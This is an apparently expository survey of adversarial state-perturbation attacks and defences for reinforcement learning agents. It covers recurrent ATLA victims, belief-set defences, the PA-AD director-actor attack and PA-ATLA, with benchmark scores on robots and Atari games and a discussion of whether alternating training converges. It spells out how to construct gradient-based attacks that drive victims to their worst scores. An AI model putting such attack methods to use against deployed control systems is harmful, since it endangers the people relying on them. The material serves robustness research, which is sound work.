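This is the test mentioned earlier, in which no penalty weight matched the paper's ATLA agents and the heaviest cut the natural reward to 1436. The penalty is lowest for a policy that acts the same way on all neighbouring observations, but a one-legged robot has to respond to small changes in its lean to stay upright. The fall in natural reward also limits how robust such a policy can be. An attacker can always show the true state, so the victim's worst-case reward cannot be higher than its natural reward.

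The ATLA agents in this comparison must be the ones with a memory, because the memoryless ATLA agent scored only 976 under the worst attack, while SA-PPO scored 1076 at κ = 0.03. The experiment is good evidence that smoothing alone can improve robustness only so far on Hopper. But the agents that did better had a memory and were also trained against a learned attacker, so we can't tell from this test how much the attacker contributed.

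## Why give the victim a memory?

The argument for memory concerns the half of each ATLA round in which the victim learns against a frozen attacker. Zhang and colleagues (2021) generalized the earlier example of Hopper's two leans into a lemma, then gave the victim a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

### A frozen attacker makes the task partially observable

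By the lemma, an SA-MDP with a fixed attacker ν is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the best policy for that POMDP is the victim's best response to ν.

To prove it, let the POMDP's observation set contain every observation the attacker ever shows, and set its observation probabilities to O(ŝ | s) = ν(ŝ | s). The true state and the rewards follow the same rules in both problems, and the victim receives the same observations with the same probabilities, so every policy earns the same return.

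The proof assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. If the attacker can choose a new rule for each victim, there is no single observation function O. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the SA-MDP as a kind of robust POMDP, in which the policy must withstand a set of observation rules.

In a POMDP, the best policy generally depends on the history of observations and actions, because the history helps to identify the true state. The victim can summarise it as a belief b(s), the probability of each true state given everything so far. After an action a and a new observation ŝ′, the belief becomes

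b′(s′) ∝ ν(ŝ′ | s′) Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts which state the action has led to, and the factor in front weights that prediction by how often the attacker shows ŝ′ in each state. A memoryless victim cannot make this prediction because it keeps no earlier belief.

Memory helps the victim only if the attacker shows it the same observation in different states. The earlier attacker that always overstates Hopper's lean never does this, so the victim can counter it without memory.

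### What one remembered step is worth

Suppose the state alternates between L and R, starting from L, whatever the victim does. The victim has learned this pattern. It earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The attacker always shows a third observation, M.

A memoryless victim sees M at every step, so it must choose action L with the same probability q each time. Its expected reward is q in state L and 1 − q in state R, which averages to 1/2 for every q. A victim that remembers its last action can start with L, switch actions at every step and earn 1 each time.

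Memory helps here only because the victim knows the starting state. If the start were equally likely to be L or R, the victim could not work out which it was from the history, and a victim with memory would also average 1/2. The advantage also fades if the state sometimes fails to alternate. If this happens one time in ten, the switching victim is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2 after n steps, which is 90 per cent after one step but only 55 per cent after ten. The attacker on a simulated robot cannot hide the state this thoroughly, because its budget limits how far each reading can be from the true value.

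Memory can be just as valuable when observations fail without an attacker. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tested policies that defend a goal in robot air hockey while tracking briefly drops out. With no dropout, a recurrent policy saved 99.6 per cent of shots and a memoryless PPO policy saved 90.7 per cent. With a 400-millisecond dropout, they saved 96.9 and 33.3 per cent. The two policies differed in more than memory, but a further test isolated its effect by wiping the recurrent policy's memory at the start of each dropout, which cut its save rate from 96.0 to 50.2 per cent.

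### Solving the gridworld

Zhang and colleagues applied the lemma to the gridworld described earlier. They froze the attacker that keeps the victim running into a trap and gave the resulting POMDP to SARSOP, a planner that Kurniawati and colleagues published in 2008.

SARSOP produced a finite-state controller with eight internal states. Each internal state specifies a move, and the next observation determines which internal state follows. Eight internal states amount to three bits of memory, enough for the response to a reported cell to depend on what happened before. The controller earned close to the maximum reward despite the attack.

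This result is for the attacker that SARSOP planned against. Zhang and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the controller, so the controller's worst-case reward could be much lower. They also give no score for the best memoryless policy against the frozen attacker, so the gridworld result shows that a policy with memory can defeat this attacker, but not that memory is necessary.

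### From a planner to an LSTM

Planners such as SARSOP cannot handle problems as large as controlling the simulated robots. The difficulty is partly fundamental, since McMahan and colleagues point out that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy against one fixed attack is NP-hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave up on an exact solution and trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

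An LSTM keeps a vector of numbers, c, and updates it at every step:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The vector gₜ holds new content. The gates fₜ and iₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content to keep and how much new content to add. The network computes all three from the current input and its own previous output. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trains PPO with an LSTM for simulated computer intrusion, describes the result as a compressed representation of past observations. Unlike the belief b(s), this memory does not have to contain explicit probabilities. Training shapes it only through the rewards that follow.

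The training method is recurrent policy gradient, which Wierstra and colleagues developed in 2007. It estimates the direction in which to adjust the policy's weights θ as

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) rₜ,

where N is the number of episodes and hₜ is the history up to step t. The only difference from the memoryless formula is that the probability of each action depends on the history instead of the current observation. ATLA uses a PPO version, with the usual clipping and a critic that is also an LSTM.

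To compute the gradient, the algorithm must trace how earlier memory contents affected later actions. Zhang and colleagues did this over at most 100 steps, while an episode can last 1,000. Training therefore gives the LSTM no direct credit for storing information that only becomes useful more than 100 steps later, although it can still retain information for that long.

The victim's LSTM has one layer of 64 units. Its only input is the observation, so the network has to infer its past actions from their effects. In the alternating example, it could not look up its last action, but it could learn to track whether the step number is odd or even.

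### The scores with memory

Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of victim with an LSTM. The worst-attack scores were as follows, with memoryless SA-PPO for comparison:

| Robot | PPO with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM | ATLA with LSTM and smoothness regularizer | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 784 | 1224 | 1772 | 1076 |
| Walker2d | 1259 | 3219 | 3239 | 2908 |
| HalfCheetah | −886 | 2485 | 4806 | 3028 |
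| Ant | −513 | 716 | 3765 | 2511 |

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims with each method and ranked them by their rewards under four of the weaker attacks. They then ran the full set of attacks on each method's median victim, which guards against reporting a lucky run.

Memory alone gives little protection. Ordinary PPO with an LSTM was still very vulnerable on all four robots, and on HalfCheetah it scored below memoryless PPO's −660. This is probably because the victim trains only on true observations. Each observation then contains the whole state, so comparing it with earlier ones would not increase the network's reward during training.

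On HalfCheetah, the LSTM victim withstood the weaker attacks better than the memoryless victim did. It kept a reward of 4768 under MAD, compared with 1836 for the memoryless victim, and 2899 under RS, compared with 489. Only the SA-RL attacker made the LSTM victim run backwards, so testing with the weaker attacks alone would have made it look more robust than it was.

**Memory helps when the victim also trains against an attacker.** Compared with memoryless ATLA, the LSTM raised the worst-attack score by 248 on Hopper, 1006 on Walker2d and 683 on Ant, each more than four times its standard error. The gain of 315 on HalfCheetah is smaller than its standard error. The natural reward also rose on every robot, for example from 2559 to 3487 on Hopper, so the extra robustness did not come from more cautious behaviour.

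ATLA with an LSTM scores higher than SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but by less than one and a half standard errors on each. On Ant, SA-PPO scores 1795 points higher, a lead of about eleven standard errors. The LSTM adds little of the smoothness that ATLA seemed to lack on Ant.

**Adding the smoothness regularizer to ATLA with an LSTM gave the highest score on every robot.** It raised the score by 2321 on HalfCheetah and 3049 on Ant, but by only 20 on Walker2d. The combined victim also had a much higher natural reward than SA-PPO on HalfCheetah (6157 against 3632) and Ant (5359 against 4292). On Walker2d, its lead over SA-PPO under the worst attack is only about 1.6 standard errors.

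### The missing control

The combined victim uses an LSTM, the smoothness regularizer and training against a learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested each of these alone, the LSTM with the attacker, and all three together, but they did not test an LSTM with the regularizer and no attacker.

Without that test, we cannot tell from the 2021 scores how much alternating training contributed to the combined result. On Ant, the regularizer alone scored 2511 and the full combination scored 3765, but the difference could come from the attacker or the memory. Nakanishi and colleagues trained the missing kind of victim in 2025. Its score under the worst attack was higher than ATLA's on Ant and lower on the other three robots.

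The regularizer also changed between SA-PPO and the combined victim. SA-PPO computes its bounds with convex relaxation, which takes a lot of computation for an LSTM, so Zhang and colleagues instead searched for a bad observation with two noisy gradient steps. This search can miss the worst observation, which makes the penalty too small. The combined victim's penalty weight was ten times SA-PPO's on Hopper and more than thirty times on Ant, but the weights are not directly comparable because the two methods measure the change differently. Like the other ATLA victims, the combined victim trained for longer than SA-PPO on the three smaller robots.

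### Attackers that adapt to the memory

The lemma describes the victim's best response to a fixed attacker, but at test time the attacker learns against a fixed victim. In the threat model of *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker has access to the victim's policy and all its defences, which would include any memory.

In principle, giving the victim a memory cannot lower its highest achievable worst-case return. A recurrent victim can always ignore its memory and act as a memoryless one. An attacker gains nothing from memory against such a victim, since the strongest attack on a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. The HalfCheetah result shows that PPO does not necessarily find the best recurrent policy.

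The attacker has a larger problem to solve when the victim does use its memory. McMahan and colleagues note that the problem is still an MDP if the victim uses a limited amount of history, but the state must include that history. With 10 possible observations, a victim that remembers the last five can have 100,000 different histories. For the LSTM victim, the attacker's state would include the network's 64 stored numbers and its 64 previous outputs, which on Hopper would increase the state from 11 numbers to 139.

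PPO may have had more trouble finding a strong attacker for recurrent victims, even though the attackers in the 2021 tests had a memory whenever the victim did. RS did more damage than SA-RL on five victims, four of which had a memory, so the true worst-case scores of at least some recurrent victims may be well below their SA-RL scores.

A changing attacker also makes the victim's inferences less reliable. In the belief formula, ν is the rule of a particular attacker. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that this rule keeps changing during training and is unknown at test time. They propose a belief consisting of all true states consistent with the observations so far, which requires knowing only the attacker's budget. At each step, the victim works out which states it could have reached from the previous set,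 then removes those farther from the new observation than the budget allows.

Suppose a robot moves forward by exactly 0.1 per step, and the attacker's budget is 0.075. The robot observes a position of 0.30, so its true position is between 0.225 and 0.375. After one step, it must be between 0.325 and 0.475. If the next observation is 0.50, the true position must also be between 0.425 and 0.575. Both conditions hold only between 0.425 and 0.475, a range one third as wide as a single observation would allow.

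The attacker can prevent this by making its errors consistent. If it overstates the position by 0.075 both times, the second observation is 0.40 and the range does not narrow. Memory therefore restricts the attacker even when it does not reveal the true position, because changing the error from step to step gives the victim information.

Sun and Zheng's victim picks the action whose worst Q-value over the set of possible true states is highest. For large problems, they approximate this set with an LSTM that tracks several guesses about the true state. They train it on episodes in which both the victim and the attacker act at random. The exact set always contains the true state if the attacker stays within its budget, but the approximation may not. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that manipulates the victim's belief.

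A false observation can also remain in the victim's memory and affect later actions. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in four versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and keeps a recurrent summary of what it has seen. These victims observed images and had no robust training. The attacks used the victim's gradients rather than a learned attacker.

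Attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more harm than attacks on the second half. One of the four agents averaged 0.75 across four tasks under early attacks and 0.81 under late ones, where 1 is the maximum score. Attacking every frame reduced its average to 0.58, while attacking every fourth frame left it at 0.94, which suggests that true observations in between help the memory recover. An attacker in the ATLA tests can alter every observation, so the victim gets no true observations to help its memory recover.

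Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to false information in the memory. But an early attack can also leave a robot in a bad position for the rest of the episode, which would hurt a memoryless victim too. All four agents had a memory, so there was no memoryless agent for comparison. Of five types of attack, the one aimed directly at the contents of the memory was the most damaging in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task, while attacks on the agent's value estimate were the most damaging in 32.

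## How does the policy-directed attacker work?

SA-RL's task grows with the size of the observation, and a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 coordinates. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), who propose an attack on image-based policies in *SEBA*, point out that with observations this large, the attacker needs many more episodes to explore the possible changes, and the gradient estimates it learns from become weak and noisy.

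A rough calculation shows how weak random shifts can be. Suppose the victim's output is a linear function of n coordinates, all with weights of the same size. The best attack shifts every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that helps, so its total effect is n times that of a single shift. A random attack shifts each coordinate up or down by chance, so most of the effects cancel and the total is typically only √n times that of a single shift. Random shifts therefore achieve about 1/√n of the best attack's effect, which is about 30 per cent on Hopper, 9 per cent on Ant and less than 1 per cent on the image. An untrained SA-RL attacker starts with random shifts, and on images hardly any of them change what the victim does, so the attacker has almost nothing to learn from.

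Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) to avoid searching among observations by trial and error. A director, trained by reinforcement learning, picks how the victim's action should shift. An actor then uses the victim's gradients to find an observation that causes that shift. Unlike the "actor" in actor-critic methods, this actor has no weights to train. The director's task is much smaller than SA-RL's because action spaces are usually much smaller than observation spaces. An Atari game, for example, has at most 18 actions.

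### An attack as a change of policy

When the attacker ν shows the victim ν(s) in place of the true state s, the victim draws its action from π(· | ν(s)). A victim that saw the true state but followed the policy

π_ν(a | s) = π(a | ν(s))

would behave in exactly the same way. Every observation attack therefore amounts to replacing the victim's policy with another one.

The budget limits which replacements are possible. The reachable policy set contains every policy that some allowed attacker can produce:

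Π_ε(π) = { π_ν : ν(s) is in B(s) for every state s }.

The admissible adversarial policy set, as Sun and colleagues call it, contains every policy the attacker can make the victim follow. The attacker chooses separately in each state, so it can pair any action distribution it can produce in one state with any it can produce in another. If the victim's network is continuous, the distributions the attacker can produce in a single state form one connected region around the victim's own.

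The strongest attack produces the policy in this set with the lowest value. This formulation separates two problems that SA-RL has to solve together. The effect of a policy change on the victim's reward depends only on the environment, and the director learns it by trial and error. The observation that produces the change depends only on the victim's network, which the actor can differentiate to find it.

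### Why the attacker should push as far as it can

Computing the whole reachable set would mean running every allowed observation through the network. Sun and colleagues prove that the attacker needs only its outermost boundary. In each state, draw a straight line from the victim's own action distribution in some direction. The boundary contains the last reachable point on that line. Formally, a reachable policy π′ is on the boundary if, in every state s, there is no θ > 0 for which

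π′(· | s) + θ [π′(· | s) − π(· | s)]

is also reachable. The theorem states that in any finite MDP at least one optimal attack lies on this boundary.

The proof relies on a result from *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi et al., 2019). If two policies differ in only one state, one has a value at least as high as the other's from every starting state. Moving along the line between them changes the value in only one direction.

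A small case shows why. Suppose a victim in state s takes the first of two actions with probability q. Action i earns rᵢ and leads back to s with probability kᵢ. Otherwise the episode ends. The victim's value is then

V(q) = [q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂] / [1 − γ (q k₁ + (1 − q) k₂)].

This is a ratio of two linear functions of q with a positive denominator, so it rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, with no low point in the middle.

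An optimal attack may stop short of the boundary in some state. Moving from the victim's own distribution to the attack's distribution cannot have raised the victim's value, because the attacker could have shown the true state instead. Moving further along the same line cannot raise it either. The attacker can therefore move out to the boundary, one state at a time, without weakening the attack.

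In some states, the victim may already act as badly as any allowed observation could make it, so the best attack is to show the true state. The formal definition excludes that choice. The theorem therefore needs a convention that the victim's own distribution counts as the boundary in any direction where nothing else is reachable. The actor's formula already follows this convention.

The attacker now only chooses a direction in each state, because the budget determines the distance. With three actions, the possible action distributions form a triangle, so a single angle specifies the direction.

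### The director and the actor

The director faces an MDP with the original states and discount factor. Its action is a direction d, a list with one number between −1 and 1 for each of the victim's actions. The numbers add up to zero, because raising the probability of one action must lower that of others. If g(d, s) is the observation that the actor finds for direction d in state s, the transition probabilities and rewards are

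p̂(s′ | s, d) = Σₐ π(a | g(d, s)) p(s′ | s, a),

R̂(s, d) = − Σₐ π(a | g(d, s)) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. As in SA-RL, the victim is part of the environment and the attacker earns the negative of its reward. The actor is now part of the environment too.

The actor's formula depends on how the victim chooses its actions. For a victim that draws its action at random from a finite list, write Δ(ŝ) = π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s) for the shift that an observation ŝ causes. The actor solves

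g(d, s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of ‖Δ(ŝ)‖, subject to Δ(ŝ)ᵀ d = ‖Δ(ŝ)‖ ‖d‖.

The constraint holds only if the shift points exactly along d or is zero. The actor thus finds the largest reachable shift in the director's direction, and shows the true state if there is none. Because this constraint is hard to satisfy exactly, the implementation maximises

‖Δ(ŝ)‖ + λ cos(Δ(ŝ), d)

instead, where the cosine is 1 for a shift along d and −1 for a shift in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues set λ to 1.

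A deterministic victim always takes its most probable action, so the director simply names a target action a*. The actor looks for the observation that puts a* furthest ahead of its closest rival:

g(a*, s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of [π(a* | ŝ) − max over a ≠ a* of π(a | ŝ)].

If the result is positive, the victim takes the target action. If it is negative, no allowed observation would have made the victim take it.

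For a robot, the director outputs a target vector of torques, and the actor brings the victim's action μ(ŝ) as close to it as possible:

g(a*, s) = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(ŝ) − a*‖.

If the victim adds random noise to its torques, μ is the mean of the noisy torques. Another version also controls the spread of the noise by matching the victim's whole action distribution to a normal distribution around the target.

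The boundary theorem concerns the probabilities of actions and does not apply to torques. A robot's reward is not a linear function of its torques, so a half-strength push could do more harm than a full one. The robot version of the attack does not depend on the theorem, because an exact actor makes the victim produce any reachable action the director chooses, whether or not it is on the boundary.

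### One step with three actions

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate one step. In the true state, a victim goes left, stays or goes right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected return from then on, including the effect of later attacks, is 10 after left, 6 after staying and 2 after right. Its value is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.2. The budget allows four false observations. The director has learned that left is good for the victim and right is bad, so it outputs d = (−1, 0, 1).

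| Observation | Left, stay, right | Length of shift | Cosine with d | Victim's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | – | 7.2 |
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.14 | 1 | 6.4 |
| B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.28 | 1 | 5.6 |
| C | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| D | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.8 | 9.4 |

Only A and B shift the policy exactly along d, and B shifts it further, so the actor shows the victim B. The relaxed objective with λ = 1 gives scores of 1.14, 1.28, 0.92 and −0.31 for A to D, so it also selects B. MAD, which maximizes the policy change in any direction, would show D and raise the victim's value.

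The victim now draws its action from B's distribution. If it goes right and earns a reward of 1, the algorithm stores the state, the direction, the reward −1 and the next state. After enough such steps, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director. The director isn't given the table's last column, so it has to learn from the rewards which directions harm the victim.

The relaxed actor can choose poorly. If B were not available and A's shift were only a tenth as long, the actor would still choose A over C because A's cosine is perfect, even though C would do far more damage. The director could compensate by learning to output a direction closer to C's, which may be why λ mattered little in practice. When Sun and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 5 on Pong, the victim's score under attack stayed between −18 and −20.

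### What the theory guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD, like SA-RL, has an optimal formulation. For any finite MDP, victim and budget, an optimal director and an exact actor together form a strongest possible attacker. The proof does not cover the approximations that make the method practical.

One of these is the actor's search. The standard implementation takes a single gradient step, using the fast gradient sign method:

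ŝ = s + ε sign(∇J),

where J is the actor's objective and the gradient is with respect to the observation. Each coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget, up or down. This would be the best choice if J were linear within the budget. It is a reasonable approximation for a tiny change to an image, but less so for a robot whose sensor readings may shift by 15 per cent of a standard deviation. Against Atari victims with robust training, which are harder to attack, Sun and colleagues used 30 smaller steps instead.

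The attack's strength also depends on how well the director is trained. Sun and colleagues argue that a trained director is still likely to come closer to its optimum than an SA-RL attacker, because its learning problem is smaller. The actor's approximations may therefore weaken the attack less than poor exploration weakens SA-RL.

Sun and colleagues' test on MountainCar, whose observation has only two numbers, supports this. PA-AD lowered a victim's score to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200, while SA-RL reached only −128 in the same number of training steps. The size of the observation cannot explain that gap, which they attribute to MountainCar's sparse rewards, since these give an attacker little guidance while it explores. A small random shift often leaves a deterministic victim's action unchanged, whereas a PA-AD director tries different actions from the start.

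Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the victim's weights, because its actor uses them to compute gradients. An outsider who can only watch the victim therefore cannot run the attack directly. The outsider could attack a copy of the victim instead, as in the snooping attack, but would lose the optimality guarantee. Needing the weights is not a problem in alternating training, because whoever trains the victim has them.

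### Undefended Atari victims

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn an action-value function and take the action with the highest value. They trained the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers for 5 million frames each and averaged every score over 1,000 episodes. The table also gives the lowest score among five attacks that need no learned attacker. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

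| Game | Budget | No attack | Best of five fixed attacks | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |

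PA-AD made the Pong victim lose every point. It was the strongest attack on every game, although its lead on Seaquest was too small to be meaningful. SA-RL did almost no harm on four of the seven games.

The victim's gradients account for much of PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL. SA-RL learns its attack without those gradients, and on Pong it does far less damage than the best fixed attack, which uses them and involves no learning. The director's planning adds more on RoadRunner and Alien, where PA-AD does much more damage than any fixed attack.

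An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 steps. Every budget in the table is less than half a step, and a budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one, so storing the altered image in the usual format would round the change away. The attacker would have to alter the numbers after the image has been converted for the network. The scores are good evidence that the networks are fragile, but they do not show that someone could carry out these attacks by changing what a camera sees.

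SA-RL remained weaker than PA-AD even with a larger budget. Huang and colleagues attacked Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with a budget of 8/255, more than 150 times the budget Sun and colleagues used on Pong. PA-AD reduced the Pong score from 21 to −21, while SA-RL reduced it only to 18. On Alien, PA-AD reduced the score from 8858 to 443, and SA-RL reduced it to 7400.

The same paper's attack, SEBA, reached 3 on Pong and 982 on Alien without access to the victim's gradients. It learns a Q-function from the victim's behaviour under attack, then uses that Q-function's gradients to train a network that generates image changes. This suggests that SA-RL fails on images because it explores thousands of pixel changes by trial and error, not simply because it treats the victim as a black box.

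Later scores under the name PA-AD may come from a different attack, in which case a weak result is not evidence against the original. For robots that observe images, Huang and colleagues adapted PA-AD to use SEBA's generator network, and they describe it as a policy that outputs the image change. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents with learned world models, gives pseudocode for "PA-AD" in which a learned policy also outputs the observation change, which is SA-RL's design and has neither a director nor a gradient-based actor.

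### Undefended robots

On the four MuJoCo robots, Sun and colleagues attacked the same ordinary PPO victims that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021. They trained 50 PA-AD attackers per victim and reported the strongest. Nakanishi and colleagues later ran both attacks on their own victims, trained with PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for acting randomly. They trained each kind of attacker with both algorithms. The table gives the lowest average reward for each kind of attacker.

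| Robot | Sun, PPO victim: SA-RL | PA-AD | Nakanishi, PPO victim: SA-RL | PA-AD | Nakanishi, SAC victim: SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 160 | 871 | 1460 | 2979 | 3070 |
| Walker2d | 1086 | 804 | 540 | 624 | 1911 | 337 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −356 | −128 | −65 | −51 | 1171 |
| Ant | −872 | −2580 | 511 | −404 | −1953 | −1047 |

In the original tests, PA-AD was stronger than SA-RL on three robots, and its lead was by far the largest on Ant. The number of attempts does not explain this, because the SA-RL scores match those from 2021, when Zhang and colleagues picked the best of 100 to 200 attackers. The director's task also shrinks most on Ant, from 111 numbers to 8.

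HalfCheetah is the exception. SA-RL leads there by 304 points, which is more than five standard errors and so unlikely to be noise. PA-AD therefore did not find the optimal attack. The single gradient step may be one reason, but no published test isolates its effect.

PA-AD did worse in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, where it was the stronger attack in only two of eight comparisons. On Ant, it was stronger against the PPO victim but weaker against the SAC victim. Each score is an average over 20 episodes, and the Walker2d scores against PPO are too noisy to rank. The victims were also new, so the tests don't directly check the 2021 figures. Still, the results contradict the idea that PA-AD is always the better attack on robots, even when the observation is large.

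PA-AD seems easier to train well. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each attack on Walker2d, where the undefended victim earns a reward of 4472. Most SA-RL attackers left its reward between 4000 and 4500, and only one brought it below 2000, compared with about a fifth of the PA-AD attackers. On Ant, PA-AD also did considerable damage before the director had learned much, because even a poorly chosen target makes the actor push the victim's action a long way. Before training, a PA-AD attacker resembles MAD, while an SA-RL attacker resembles random noise. An experimenter with time for only a few attempts could easily conclude that a victim is robust when the SA-RL attacker had just trained badly.

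### PA-ATLA

PA-ATLA replaces ATLA's SA-RL attacker with PA-AD and trains the victim and the director in turns, as ATLA does with its victim and attacker. For a robot, the action stored for the director is the target torque vector instead of the change to the observation.

The actor needs no training phase, since it always uses the victim's current weights. If an update to the victim makes an old false observation harmless, the actor immediately searches for a new one that produces the same shift in action. In ATLA, the attacker network must learn both the new weakness and how to exploit it. A PA-ATLA victim also faces damaging attacks from the first rounds, whereas an ATLA victim at first faces perturbations close to random noise.

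Because the one-step actor relies on the victim's gradients, the victim could reduce the damage by making those gradients misleading near the true observation while staying just as sensitive to other changes within the budget. The actor would then fail, but a different attacker might still succeed. SA-RL can be used to check for this because it does not use the victim's gradients. On the simulated robots, PA-ATLA victims withstood SA-RL nearly as well as ATLA victims did.

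SA-RL is too weak on images to provide the same check for Atari. Sun and colleagues tested PA-ATLA on one Atari game, BankHeist, using advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy algorithm similar to PPO but without its clipping. They compared it with an undefended victim, with victims that trained against two fixed attacks, and with SA-A2C, which uses the smoothness regularizer. MinBest makes the victim's best action less probable. The scores are averages over 50 episodes:

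| Victim | No attack | SA-RL, 1/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | SA-RL, 3/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended A2C | 1228 | 1132 | 436 | 928 | 284 |
| Trained against MinBest | 948 | 940 | 704 | 843 | 521 |
| Trained against MAD | 743 | 749 | 529 | 686 | 403 |
| SA-A2C | 1029 | 1067 | 836 | 972 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1076 | 1045 | 862 | 976 | 757 |

PA-ATLA had the highest score under PA-AD at both budgets. It led SA-A2C by about four standard errors at 3/255, but by less than one and a half at 1/255.

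Sun and colleagues' scores do not fully support their claim that PA-ATLA outperforms all the other robust victims under all attacks. At the smaller budget, 1/255, SA-A2C scored slightly higher than PA-ATLA under SA-RL, 1067 against 1045. The undefended victim also beat PA-ATLA at that budget under every attack except PA-AD, which PA-ATLA was trained against, so the case for PA-ATLA there rests on that one attack.

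Smoothing can protect a BankHeist victim almost completely in an easier version of the game. SA-DQN, a deep Q-network that Zhang and colleagues trained with a smoothness penalty in 2020, scored 1237 with or without a PA-AD attack at 1/255. In over 98 per cent of the states tested, a mathematical bound showed that no allowed change to the image could alter its action. SA-DQN saw one frame at a time instead of four and chose among 6 actions instead of 18, so its score is not directly comparable with PA-ATLA's 862. Sun and colleagues did not test PA-ATLA in the easier version.

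## Does alternating training converge?

In ATLA and PA-ATLA, each update to the agent or the attacker changes the problem the other was just trained to solve. The two may settle into a stable pair of policies, or they may keep changing in response to each other until training ends.

### What convergence could mean

The strictest meaning is that the two policies reach the Nash equilibrium described earlier. Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies (π, ν) is from one:

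max over π′ of J(π′, ν) − min over ν′ of J(π, ν′).

We can measure how far a victim and attacker are from equilibrium by adding the amount the victim could gain by switching to its best response to the amount by which the attacker could lower the victim's return by switching to its own. This sum is zero only at an equilibrium. Computing it requires fully training a new attacker against the current victim and a new victim against the current attacker.

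For someone who wants to use the victim, it may be enough that its worst-case return stops changing, even if the attacker is still switching between equally damaging attacks. Checking this takes a lot of compute because it requires training new attackers against several saved versions of the victim.

A flat reward curve is the easiest evidence of convergence to collect, because the training program already records the reward. But the curve only shows how each victim performs against the current attacker, and both can change a lot while the reward stays the same.

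### Two players that never settle

A one-step game shows how this can happen. The true state is L or R with equal probability, and the victim earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. The attacker either reports the state truthfully or swaps L and R, and the victim either trusts the report or inverts it.

| Victim's return | Attacker truthful | Attacker swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Victim trusts | 1 | 0 |
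| Victim inverts | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker reports observations truthfully and the victim trusts them. The attacker's best response is to swap the observations, and the victim's best response to that is to invert them. The attacker then goes back to reporting truthfully, and the victim goes back to trusting, so after four updates both are where they began. The trusting victim and the inverting victim each have a worst-case return of 0.

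A victim that trusts its observation at random half the time earns 1/2 on average against either attacker, and an attacker that swaps observations half the time holds every victim to that same average. These two strategies form the game's equilibrium, but training each side to best respond to a deterministic opponent never reaches it.

The cycle would not show up in the reward curves, because both would be flat. ATLA collects the victim's batch just after the attacker has adapted, so the victim's recorded reward would be 0 in every round. It collects the attacker's batch just after the victim has adapted, so the victim's reward in that batch would always be 1.

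PPO takes small steps instead of jumping to a best response, but small steps do not necessarily help. Let q be the probability that the victim trusts the report, and p the probability that the attacker is truthful. The victim's return is then

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

Suppose the players take turns, each moving its own probability by 0.1 times the slope of J, starting from q = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The probabilities circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. One circuit takes about 31 rounds, during which q swings between roughly 0.9 and 0.1. The victim's worst-case return, the smaller of q and 1 − q, moves between 0.1 and 0.5, so how robust the trained victim is depends on when training stops.

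The average of q over a full circuit is 1/2. Saving every version of the victim and drawing one at random for each episode would therefore give a nearly optimal policy, even though most of the saved versions are poor.

### When the order of max and min matters

ATLA's objective is a max-min, in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker responds. In a min-max, the attacker commits first. Responding second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min cannot be higher than the min-max. In the game above, the max-min is 0 and the min-max is 1 when policies are deterministic, but both are 1/2 when policies can be random. An equilibrium requires the two to be equal, and Nakanishi and colleagues write them as equal when they define the goal of alternating training.

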